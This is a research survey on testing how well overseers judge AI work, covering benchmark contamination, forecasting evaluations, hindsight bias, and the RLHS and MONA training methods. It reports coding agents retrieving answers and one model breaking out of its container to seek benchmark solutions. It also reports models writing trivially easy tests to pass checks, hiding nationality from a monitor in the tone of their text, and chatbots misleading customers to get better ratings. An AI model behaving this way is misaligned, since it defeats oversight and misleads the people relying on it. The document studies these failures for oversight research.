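Keeping the tasks private protects against a model remembering the answers or looking them up, as long as the answers have never been published. OpenAI recommends this approach and cites GDPval, for which experts wrote the tasks privately. Cursor built CursorBench from non-public code. Such tasks are expensive to produce, and outsiders can't audit the labels. They also aren't fully private, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the developer the tasks.

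An easier precaution is a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that AI developers can recognize the files and filter them out of training data. This works only if every developer applies the filter, and it doesn't remove the original sources. Django's code and release notes contain the `edit_only` parameter but no canary string, so a developer could filter out every copy of SWE-bench and still train a model on the answer.

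Another approach is to use only tasks that are newer than the model's training data. Two projects collect such tasks continuously:

- Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* started with 1,319 tasks. In September 2025 its developers announced that they would add 50 Python tasks a month, and they have since released sets for other programming languages (January 2026) and for Windows (March 2026).
- SWE-rebench had 860 Python tasks in June 2026 and was still adding monthly sets, according to Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*.

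Answers to new benchmark tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Microsoft warned that Claude 4.5 might have seen some of SWE-bench-Live's answers, because the model's training data ran to July 2025. SWE-bench-Live keeps two subsets frozen so that scores stay comparable, but each new model is more likely to have seen their answers.

New tasks are also scarce. If 50 tasks are released each month and an agent fails 30% of them, an experimenter gets 15 defective patches a month and needs about seven months to collect 100. An agent with network access can still look up the answers to new tasks, because each task is built from a fix that is already public.

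Limiting network access stops an agent from retrieving the answer only if the project's later history is also removed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes web search and project history as two ways to reach the same answer. Cutting off the network completely is difficult because some tasks need to download software. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent can reach only the server that runs its model, but the network is reopened for grading because 32 tasks require downloads. Dan and colleagues also had to disable web tools that ran outside the container, where the block did not apply.

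Blocking only some sources leaves agents other ways to find the answers. After Poolside blocked GitHub, agents looked for the fixes in web archives and package registries, which distribute released versions of the same projects. Jain's restricted setup still allows access to package registries, so its lower scores may still include some copied fixes. Willison (2026) describes a complete failure of containment, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its container and into the systems of the company Hugging Face to look for a benchmark's solutions.

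When Adams and colleagues added an instruction not to look up solutions, a model that was especially prone to copying did so less often but didn't stop. The instruction at least rules out the explanation that an agent copied because it hadn't been told not to.

Re-grading means applying the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the container and running the tests there. This catches anything the agent altered outside its patch. It can't catch a fake library inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also search patches for signs of one. Neither re-grading nor a closed network stops an agent from passing with a memorized fix, which needs no download and works in any container.

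### Looking for copies afterwards

Experimenters can also look for copying after the run. In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) checked what share of the patches in each submission contained the exact reference patch, ignoring comments. The average on SWE-bench Verified was 6.7%, and the highest rate, apart from one outlier, was 13%. SWE-bench plans to question any submission above 20%.

The outlier's 78.7% rate came from about 1,700 patches that did not belong in the file. On the 500 tasks that counted, its rate was a normal 3.2%. Exact matching also misses copies that an agent has slightly reworded, and it flags short fixes that any competent programmer would write the same way.

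Experimenters can make the reference outcome wrong by mishandling a suspicious run. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) counts a successful run as a failure if its log contains either of two commands for viewing the project's history. This may be a reasonable penalty when comparing agents, but in a study of overseers it would label a working patch as defective and mark an overseer who correctly accepted it as wrong. Leaving the run out would be better. Similarly, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic excludes tasks with signs of memorization from its headline scores.

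### When the answer reaches the overseer

An experimenter can hide the answer from the agent in all these ways and still let it reach the overseer. The overseer often works later, in a different environment, and may be a different model. A task can date from after the agent's training cutoff but before the overseer's. An overseer with web access, whether a model or a person, can find the original pull request. If the agent retrieved the fix, an overseer who receives the full log may get a copy too.

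An overseer who knows the official fix can compare the patch with it without working out whether the patch does what the issue asks. The experiment then tests recall or search instead of judgment. Suppose a reviewer remembers the fix for half of the tasks, and the wrong patches are split evenly between those tasks and the rest. If it catches 90% of the wrong patches where it remembers the fix and 50% elsewhere, its measured catch rate is 70%. On new work, where there is no fix to remember, it would catch 50%.

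An overseer that knows the fix can also get credit for a mistake. If it remembers the name `edit_only`, it might reject a sound patch for using a different name. The tests fail that patch too, so the wrong rejection is scored as correct.

Memory may not always help, though. Shen and colleagues found that Opus accepted wrong patches more often when it fully recalled the official fix, so an experimenter can't correct for the leak by assuming the catch rate is too high.

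The reviewer also needs to be screened for leaked answers. An experimenter can choose tasks that are newer than both models' training data, block the reviewer's network access, remove later history from its copy of the project and exclude runs in which the agent retrieved the fix. For older tasks, the experimenter can test which fixes the reviewer remembers and report its error rates on those separately from the rest. Chen and colleagues' disguise could serve the same purpose. If a reviewer's verdicts on the same patches change when the project's names are changed, it was probably relying on something other than the code it was shown.

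## Forecasting questions that resolve after the judgment

The leaks in coding studies are all possible because the answer already exists somewhere. When an overseer judges a claim about an event that hasn't happened yet, there is no answer to remember or look up. The experimenter doesn't know the answer either, so they can't reveal it by accident or use it to pick the method that scores best.

Forecasting questions also remove the need for the expert in a sandwiching experiment, who gets harder to find as models improve. These questions resolve whether or not anyone could have predicted the outcome.

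The overseer's verdict is usually a probability, which the experimenter scores once the question resolves, often using the Brier score.

A question can be easy to forecast even though its outcome is unknown, and forecasters can often see what other people expect. Many questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that about half of the market questions in the ForecastBench benchmark had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster can do well on those questions by repeating the market price.

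### Waiting for the answer, or going back in time

In a live evaluation, forecasters answer questions about the future, and the experimenter scores the answers once the outcomes are known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) calls this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. A model that answers a five-year question will be obsolete by the time the question resolves, so live evaluations rely on questions that resolve within weeks. The early results are noisy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), ForecastBench's operators wait 50 days before ranking a new model because they need about that much data for a reliable estimate.

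A backtest gives results immediately. The experimenter asks about events that have already resolved and tries to restrict the forecaster to what people knew at an earlier date. Developers can change a bot's instructions and rerun it on the same questions, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. But a snapshot of old news limits only what the bot reads, and the underlying model may have learned the outcome in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls leakage through the supplied material feature leakage and leakage through training parametric leakage.

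Asking only about events after the model's training data ends should prevent parametric leakage, but Paleka and colleagues show that the period such questions can cover is shrinking, because training data now runs closer to each model's release and new models replace old ones sooner. That leaves fewer questions, mostly about the near future.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a live evaluation. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, describe how it collects questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other five are datasets, from which software generates questions using templates, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month. A new round begins every two weeks:

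1. Ten days before the deadline, software draws the questions. Early rounds had 1,000, half of them about combinations of two events. By August 2026 a round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to Dominus.
2. Teams that enter AI systems get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time for people to answer them by hand.
3. Each entrant gives one probability per market question. For a dataset question, it gives up to eight, for dates between a week and ten years away.
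4. Every night, software checks which questions have resolved and updates the scores.

In the original design, a market question that hasn't resolved gets a provisional score based on the crowd's latest forecast. Until the question resolves, a forecaster who matches the crowd scores well even if the crowd is wrong.

To allow for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) answered a set of questions. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the median superforecaster forecast has a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so the adjusted score is −0.0173. The leaderboard converts an adjusted score $A$ to an index:

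$$\text{index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{A + C}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the market's average Brier score over all resolved questions. With $C$ at 0.0769, the superforecasters' index is 75.6. Dominus points out that their index fell 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised $C$. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

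### Where models stand in late 2026

In the 2024 round, the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above them on market questions.

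Failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality. This comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered once, in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, collected its forecasters' objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One objection is that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. The institute acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable with age and planned a new human round for fall 2026.

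The forecasting platform Metaculus compares professionals and bots more directly, by having both answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still outranked every individual bot. But in September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

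These comparisons have different weaknesses but consistent results, so the best AI systems are probably about level with the best human forecasters on questions like these. A person can no longer cite a better track record as the reason for overruling a leading system's forecast.

### High scores without foresight

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which a forecaster can get a good score without being good at forecasting. The simplest is that a question's presence in a backtest can give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the answers are being graded in 2025 can rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had this problem. The remedy is to use only questions that could have been confirmed either way by the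 grading date.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because the question itself can reveal the answer. One example is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method got only 55% and 59%, respectively.

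Search engines also leak later information, even when the experimenter restricts results by date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date had no strong political meaning until 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another discussed the Electoral College, and the search engine probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. A filter that removes pages containing later facts would miss this second kind of leak. A fixed archive with an older or simpler search method would avoid it, but would also find fewer relevant pages.

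The training cutoffs that models state are unreliable. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers stated in the prompt that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, November 15. The answer might have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend asking only about events after a model's release, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

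A model can also match human forecasters by copying their odds. From May 2023, people on Manifold bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and a model that has read the page can repeat their odds. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the odds and scoring only how much it improves on them.

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the index, and 75% of the 273 leaderboard entries score no higher. A stricter test compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day of the deadline. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. But the deadline-day price is more accurate than the one the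 forecasters saw, so a forecaster who did worse may still have added something to the earlier price.

Finally, a forecaster can win a contest by gambling on correlated outcomes. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a contest is two-thirds likely or one-third likely. The table shows the expected log score per event. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better.

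| Forecast for every event | If events are likely | If events are unlikely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the answers to many questions depend on one coin flip, a forecaster who honestly answers 50% has the best average score. But in a contest with enough events, the winner will almost certainly be one of two gamblers, one who answers as if the coin will land heads and one who answers as if it will land tails. A national election can have the same effect as the coin flip, because it affects the answers to many other questions. Testing forecasters over several separate periods would expose the gamblers, but it would make a live evaluation take even longer.

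Paleka and colleagues don't have proof that these faults inflated any published score. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure the effect of parametric leakage.

### Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

The usual check for parametric leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check fails. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's information becomes more outdated as time passes after its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this decline from leakage, however many questions there are.

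They also work out how much a partial memory helps. Suppose a model's honest forecast is $h$, the outcome is $y$ (1 or 0), and the model moves a fraction $w$ of the way from $h$ toward $y$ because it half remembers what happened. Its forecast is $(1-w)h + wy$, and its Brier score is

$$(1-w)^2(h-y)^2$$

If a model with no memory of the outcome forecasts 60% and the event happens, its squared error is 0.16. If partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. The absolute reduction is largest when the outcome is surprising, because the forecast made without memory then has the most error to remove.

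Measuring leakage takes information from outside the backtest, and Zhang and Stadie use two sources:

- A known cutoff. Honest skill should decline gradually, but memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden jump in the Brier score there indicates leakage near that date.
- A clean control. This is a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes but whose honest skill changes over time in the same way. The experimenter subtracts the control's change from the target's, and what remains is the estimated leakage.

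Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.08 better before its cutoff than after it, and the control model's score is 0.05 better over the same periods (these numbers are invented). The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.03, so a measured score of 0.12 on the earlier questions becomes 0.15 after adjustment. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimate will be too high. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a poorly matched control, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the apparent leakage rose to 0.055 for a model that had shown no significant leakage with a better-matched one.

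The test of the methods compared two copies of a model trained on news-style documents about 988 questions. The documents were the same except that only the first copy's stated the outcomes. That copy had no advantage on questions without such documents. A single document improved its Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. For comparison, the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench is 0.017.

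The experiment also showed that the cutoff method can overstate how much the planted outcomes helped. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052, but the true average benefit on the affected questions was 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean toward "no", which made its later forecasts worse and enlarged the jump. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump as a sign of contamination, not as an amount to subtract from every score.

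GPT-5.5 was the only clear case of leakage found among commercial models. A comparison of its backtested forecasts with forecasts that two related models had made in real time showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). A comparison with other companies' models showed a smaller jump of 0.034, which was not significant. In a separate comparison using a matched control, none of the five models tested showed significant leakage, although their uncorrected scores had suggested it. But those tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098, so leakage twice as large as the superforecasters' advantage over the market could have gone undetected.

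### What models remember about the economy

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, looked directly for memorization in models that use statements and minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, to help forecast the economy. A model given a 2021 statement may have been trained on text reporting that inflation rose in 2022.

For each of 100 quarters, the researchers gave each model only the date, such as the second quarter of 2014, and asked whether the first official estimate of economic growth was above 2%. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a strong quarter than to a weak one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for random guesses. For comparison, they used small models trained only on text from before a fixed date.

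Some of these comparison models did better than chance without knowing the answers. One whose training ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on later quarters, apparently because it associated certain dates or eras with growth. An experimenter who used 0.5 as the baseline would have mistaken that score for memory of the outcomes.

Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them did significantly better than a reader that answered each question using a version trained only on earlier text, which scored 0.48. This is good evidence of memory, but most of the modern models are also larger. After a correction for multiple tests, none of the seven did significantly better than a small model with training data through 2024, which scored 0.64.

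It is still unknown whether these memories improve forecasts. The researchers fed each model's reading of the documents into a statistical forecast of current growth, at 150 dates over 50 quarters. With the models that could have known the outcomes, the forecast error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with the memory-free reader. The test could reliably detect only improvements of 8.8% to 13.1%. Even without any text, the statistical forecast was no better than a running average of past growth, which made it poorly suited to detecting small gains.

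Arunkumar and colleagues also searched the training data of an open model, OLMo-2, for exact phrases from the committee's documents. The latest document they found was from November 2022, a year before the model's official cutoff. A stated cutoff can therefore be too late as well as too early. This matters for Zhang and Stadie's method, which tests for a jump at a particular date.

### When the resolution is wrong

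A later event doesn't always settle a forecasting question. If the question's wording doesn't cover what happened, the platform can annul it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%, and estimates a rate of 3.9% (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 8.4%) for the questions its own system generated. Annulment doesn't create label errors, but it removes questions with unclear outcomes, which may also be the hardest to judge.

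Resolving a question wrongly creates a label error. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, where people bet real money, has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways. They also cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated system that searched the web to resolve questions. That is low compared with the 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged for overly strict tests, although the tests in a flagged task don't mislabel every patch.

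Even a few wrong resolutions change how a forecaster should answer. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 99.9% to an event that happens pays a huge penalty if the platform records that it didn't. Paleka and colleagues analyze a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share $\eta$ of resolutions is wrong. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score from a cautious rule that limits every answer to the range from $t$ to $1-t$, where

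$$t = \frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}$$

If 5% of resolutions are wrong, that means keeping every forecast between 9% and 91%. An overseer with excellent judgment could score worse than one who is merely cautious.

Official data can also change after a question resolves. If the first estimate of growth is 2.1% and a later one is 1.9%, the answer to "Was growth above 2%?" changes from yes to no. Karger and colleagues resolve dataset questions using the latest available figures, so a score can change later. Arunkumar and colleagues always use the first published estimate. Either rule can work, but forecasters need to know which one applies. Revisions can also expose a forecaster in a backtest to corrected figures that nobody had at the time. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer contain the original figures.

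Even when a yes-or-no outcome is correct, scoring forecasts against it can hide the errors that matter most. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) had models forecast quantities, such as the size of an epidemic, by giving a range of possible values. More capable models did better when scored on whether the quantity would pass a single threshold (a correlation of 0.50), but worse when scored on the whole range, because they misjudged the chance of extremely high values. An overseer with a good record on yes-or-no questions may therefore judge worst cases poorly.

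### Judging a stronger model's forecast

To test oversight, an experimenter could have a stronger model make a forecast or argue for one, record a weaker judge's probability, and wait for the question to resolve. Such experiments appear to be rare. The closest ones measure the effects of advice or persuasion but don't report how often a judge rejects a bad forecast.

Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. The researchers told one assistant to follow good forecasting practice and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group used a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts. People using either of the first two assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

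The deliberately flawed assistant helped almost as much as the good one. Participants may have filtered out its bad advice, or its advice may still have been better than their own guesses. The overall accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also had many participants but only six outcomes. With one unusual question excluded, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the flawed one.

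*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) included forecasting questions in a quiz. Persuaders, either Claude or people with a financial incentive, tried to steer participants toward the right answer or a wrong one. Participants were more accurate when the persuader was truthful, and the difference was larger with Claude (1.53 in the study's regression) than with human persuaders (0.91). Participants' accuracy therefore depended more on the persuader's honesty when the persuader was Claude, which is a bad sign for oversight. The main results were the same without the forecasting questions, so those results mostly concern persuasion in general.

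ForecastBench contains something like an unplanned experiment on oversight, because its operators run their own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus calculates that the median score is 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so on the whole the models made the market's forecast worse by adjusting it.

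A better experiment would use Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference, with a strong model arguing for "yes" in one conversation and for "no" in the other. Nobody knows which conversation was the truthful one until the question resolves, so the experimenter can't reveal it. The disadvantage is that the outcome depends partly on luck. If the better-supported answer has a 70% chance of being right, the other 30% of outcomes act like wrong labels. They shrink the average score difference to 40% of what it would be with certain answers, so the experiment needs at least six times as many questions.

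Such an experiment would still mostly test how well a judge assesses claims, because an election result or a growth figure doesn't depend on whether an overseer approves an agent's work. A conditional question, such as how likely an outage is if a company deploys an agent's patch, would be closer to judging an action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts still thought AIs were behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

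Conditional questions also resolve only if the condition comes true. If an overseer rejects the patch, the company doesn't deploy it, and nobody learns whether it would have caused an outage. Real events can therefore show which acceptances were mistakes, but not which rejections were, unless the experimenter can run the rejected action in a simulation.

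## Experiments that reveal consequences in stages

A simulation also lets an experimenter reveal an action's consequences in stages. The overseer judges the action, sees some of its effects, judges again, and finally sees the full outcome, which is the same whatever the overseer decides.

In an invented example, an agent proposes to move a company's customer records to a new database. Two overseers give the probability that this will cause serious harm:

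| What the overseers have seen | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | 60% | 10% |
| The website works normally for an hour | 50% | 5% |
| The nightly billing run skips some customers | 95% | 95% |

The full outcome is that the move destroyed 3% of the records. Scored against that outcome, the first verdict has a Brier score of 0.16 for the first overseer and 0.81 for the second. Only this verdict measures foresight, and only it comes in time to stop the action. The later verdicts measure how much evidence an overseer needs. An experimenter who recorded only the last verdict would find no difference between the two overseers.

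Giving one verdict may affect the next, since people sometimes defend what they said before. To check for this, the experimenter can show a separate group the first two stages together and ask for a single verdict.

### Why the first verdict has to be locked

Overseers who already know the outcome may be unable to say what they would have thought without knowing it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on this effect, now called hindsight bias.

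In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group learned no outcome. Four other groups each read a text that ended by stating a different outcome as fact, so three of the four read something false. Students who learned no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

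Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, students had to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the average shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, they had to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the average shift was 8.7 points.

Fischhoff also describes a study of people who made predictions just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An experimenter therefore can't rely on overseers to remember their first verdict accurately.

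Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts. Chen et al. (2021) found hindsight bias again in 890 people, but the other two replications failed, including a preregistered one by Seda et al. (2025). The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but locking a verdict takes almost no effort.

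Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied the separate problem that people may judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky it was. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and similar decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. Their average rating for the decision to operate was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

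Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of this experiment with 692 people, which again found that outcomes affected the ratings. This makes the evidence for outcome bias more consistent than that for hindsight bias.

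### Good decisions that end badly

The heart operation is a reasonable choice. Counting only years of life, it gives patients an average of 13.8 more years (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 without it. But eight in every hundred patients who choose it will die from it. A reckless decision can also turn out well.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a single outcome can still be evidence about a decision if the person judging the decision doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of an overseer's approvals are careful and lead to harm 2% of the time, while the other half are careless and lead to harm 20% of the time. If an approved action causes harm, there is a 91% chance that the approval was careless. If it causes no harm, the chance is still 45%. A failure is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a success is very weak evidence that the approval was careful.

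In a simulation that includes chance events, a single run may end well or badly by luck. The experimenter can therefore run the same action many times and score the first verdict against the share of runs that end badly.

### Rating advice before and after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used simulated consequences to train chatbots that advise customers. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, people rate a conversation as soon as it ends, before they know whether the advice was good. A chatbot can therefore improve its rating by raising people's expectations.

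To express this formally, let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit they will get if the world is in state $s$ and they act on $z$. The two kinds of feedback then estimate different quantities:

$$\text{immediate} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

Here $b$ is the customer's belief about the world, which the chatbot can influence, and $P$ is the prediction of a simulator that has no access to the conversation. In the hindsight version, the conversation matters only through its effect on what the customer decides to do.

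In the main experiments, a customer visits an online shop that offers three versions of a product and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot knows each version's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and also simulated what happened after the purchase. It compared pairs of conversations, and its preferences became the training data.

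Buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1, and buying nothing has a utility of 0. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable version divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
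| After consequences simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After the model was trained on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% had bought something unsuitable. Results were similar with a second training method and in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

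The hindsight in the table is partial, so the customer learns only some of the consequences, such as whether the television they bought has 8K resolution. With oracle hindsight, where the customer gets all the hindsight information, satisfaction and utility also rose together.

### The same comparison with people

Liang and colleagues then ran a human study with two of the stages described above. Two hundred people each shopped for one product with help from a chatbot trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used that choice to measure regret.

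| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings did not indicate which chatbot was misleading people. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, they were also not significantly correlated with utility, although for the other chatbot they were. How useful first ratings are can therefore depend on how the AI system was trained. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, so the exact differences might not hold for other products.

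A theoretical result in the paper concerns how far ahead the simulation has to run. It assumes that a judge is more likely to prefer an outcome the better it is, and that a benefit $t$ steps in the future counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. If the judge sees $N$ steps, the part they miss can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

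where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards in one step. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 18 at $N=0$ and 0.09 at $N=50$. The result covers consequences that the judge doesn't see, but not consequences that the simulator gets wrong.

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator does less harm than a misled customer, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. Utility fell only slightly with the weaker simulator, which supports this. But a chatbot could learn to steer customers toward products that the simulator overrates. A shop is also easy to simulate, since a product either has a feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, or lacks it. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more adaptive simulation.

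### Keeping outcomes out of the reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about training. It concerns agents that take several steps, where an early step can make a later result look better than it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a later step also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, so an agent can learn this kind of plan even if no overseer understands it.

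Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, rewards each step separately:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The first term is the immediate reward for the step. The second is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to help.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor code passed. With MONA, the model got a lower reward in training but did better on held-out tests.

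In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched the right answer only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

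Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's prediction with a simulated outcome. A second model, which was no longer being trained, made the loan decision, and the reward for the rewritten text depended on the result. The first model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its text, and this hidden signal influenced the second model's decisions. The same problem could arise in methods like RLHS, which also reward an AI system for what a simulated person does next.

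With MONA, an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its value, and it may learn very little from a weak overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a simple game in which an agent can block a camera and score twice. In the original MONA data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and never with MONA and a perfect overseer. With a learned overseer, Heath observed no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. The training runs were very short, so longer training could improve the result or lead the agent to cheat again.

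The two arguments apply to different situations. Judging actions by their outcomes helps when the overseer's prediction is easy to manipulate but the outcome is not, as when a customer finds out whether a television has the right feature. Judging them by foresight is safer when the agent can influence how the outcome looks. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering someone in a single reply, and they don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

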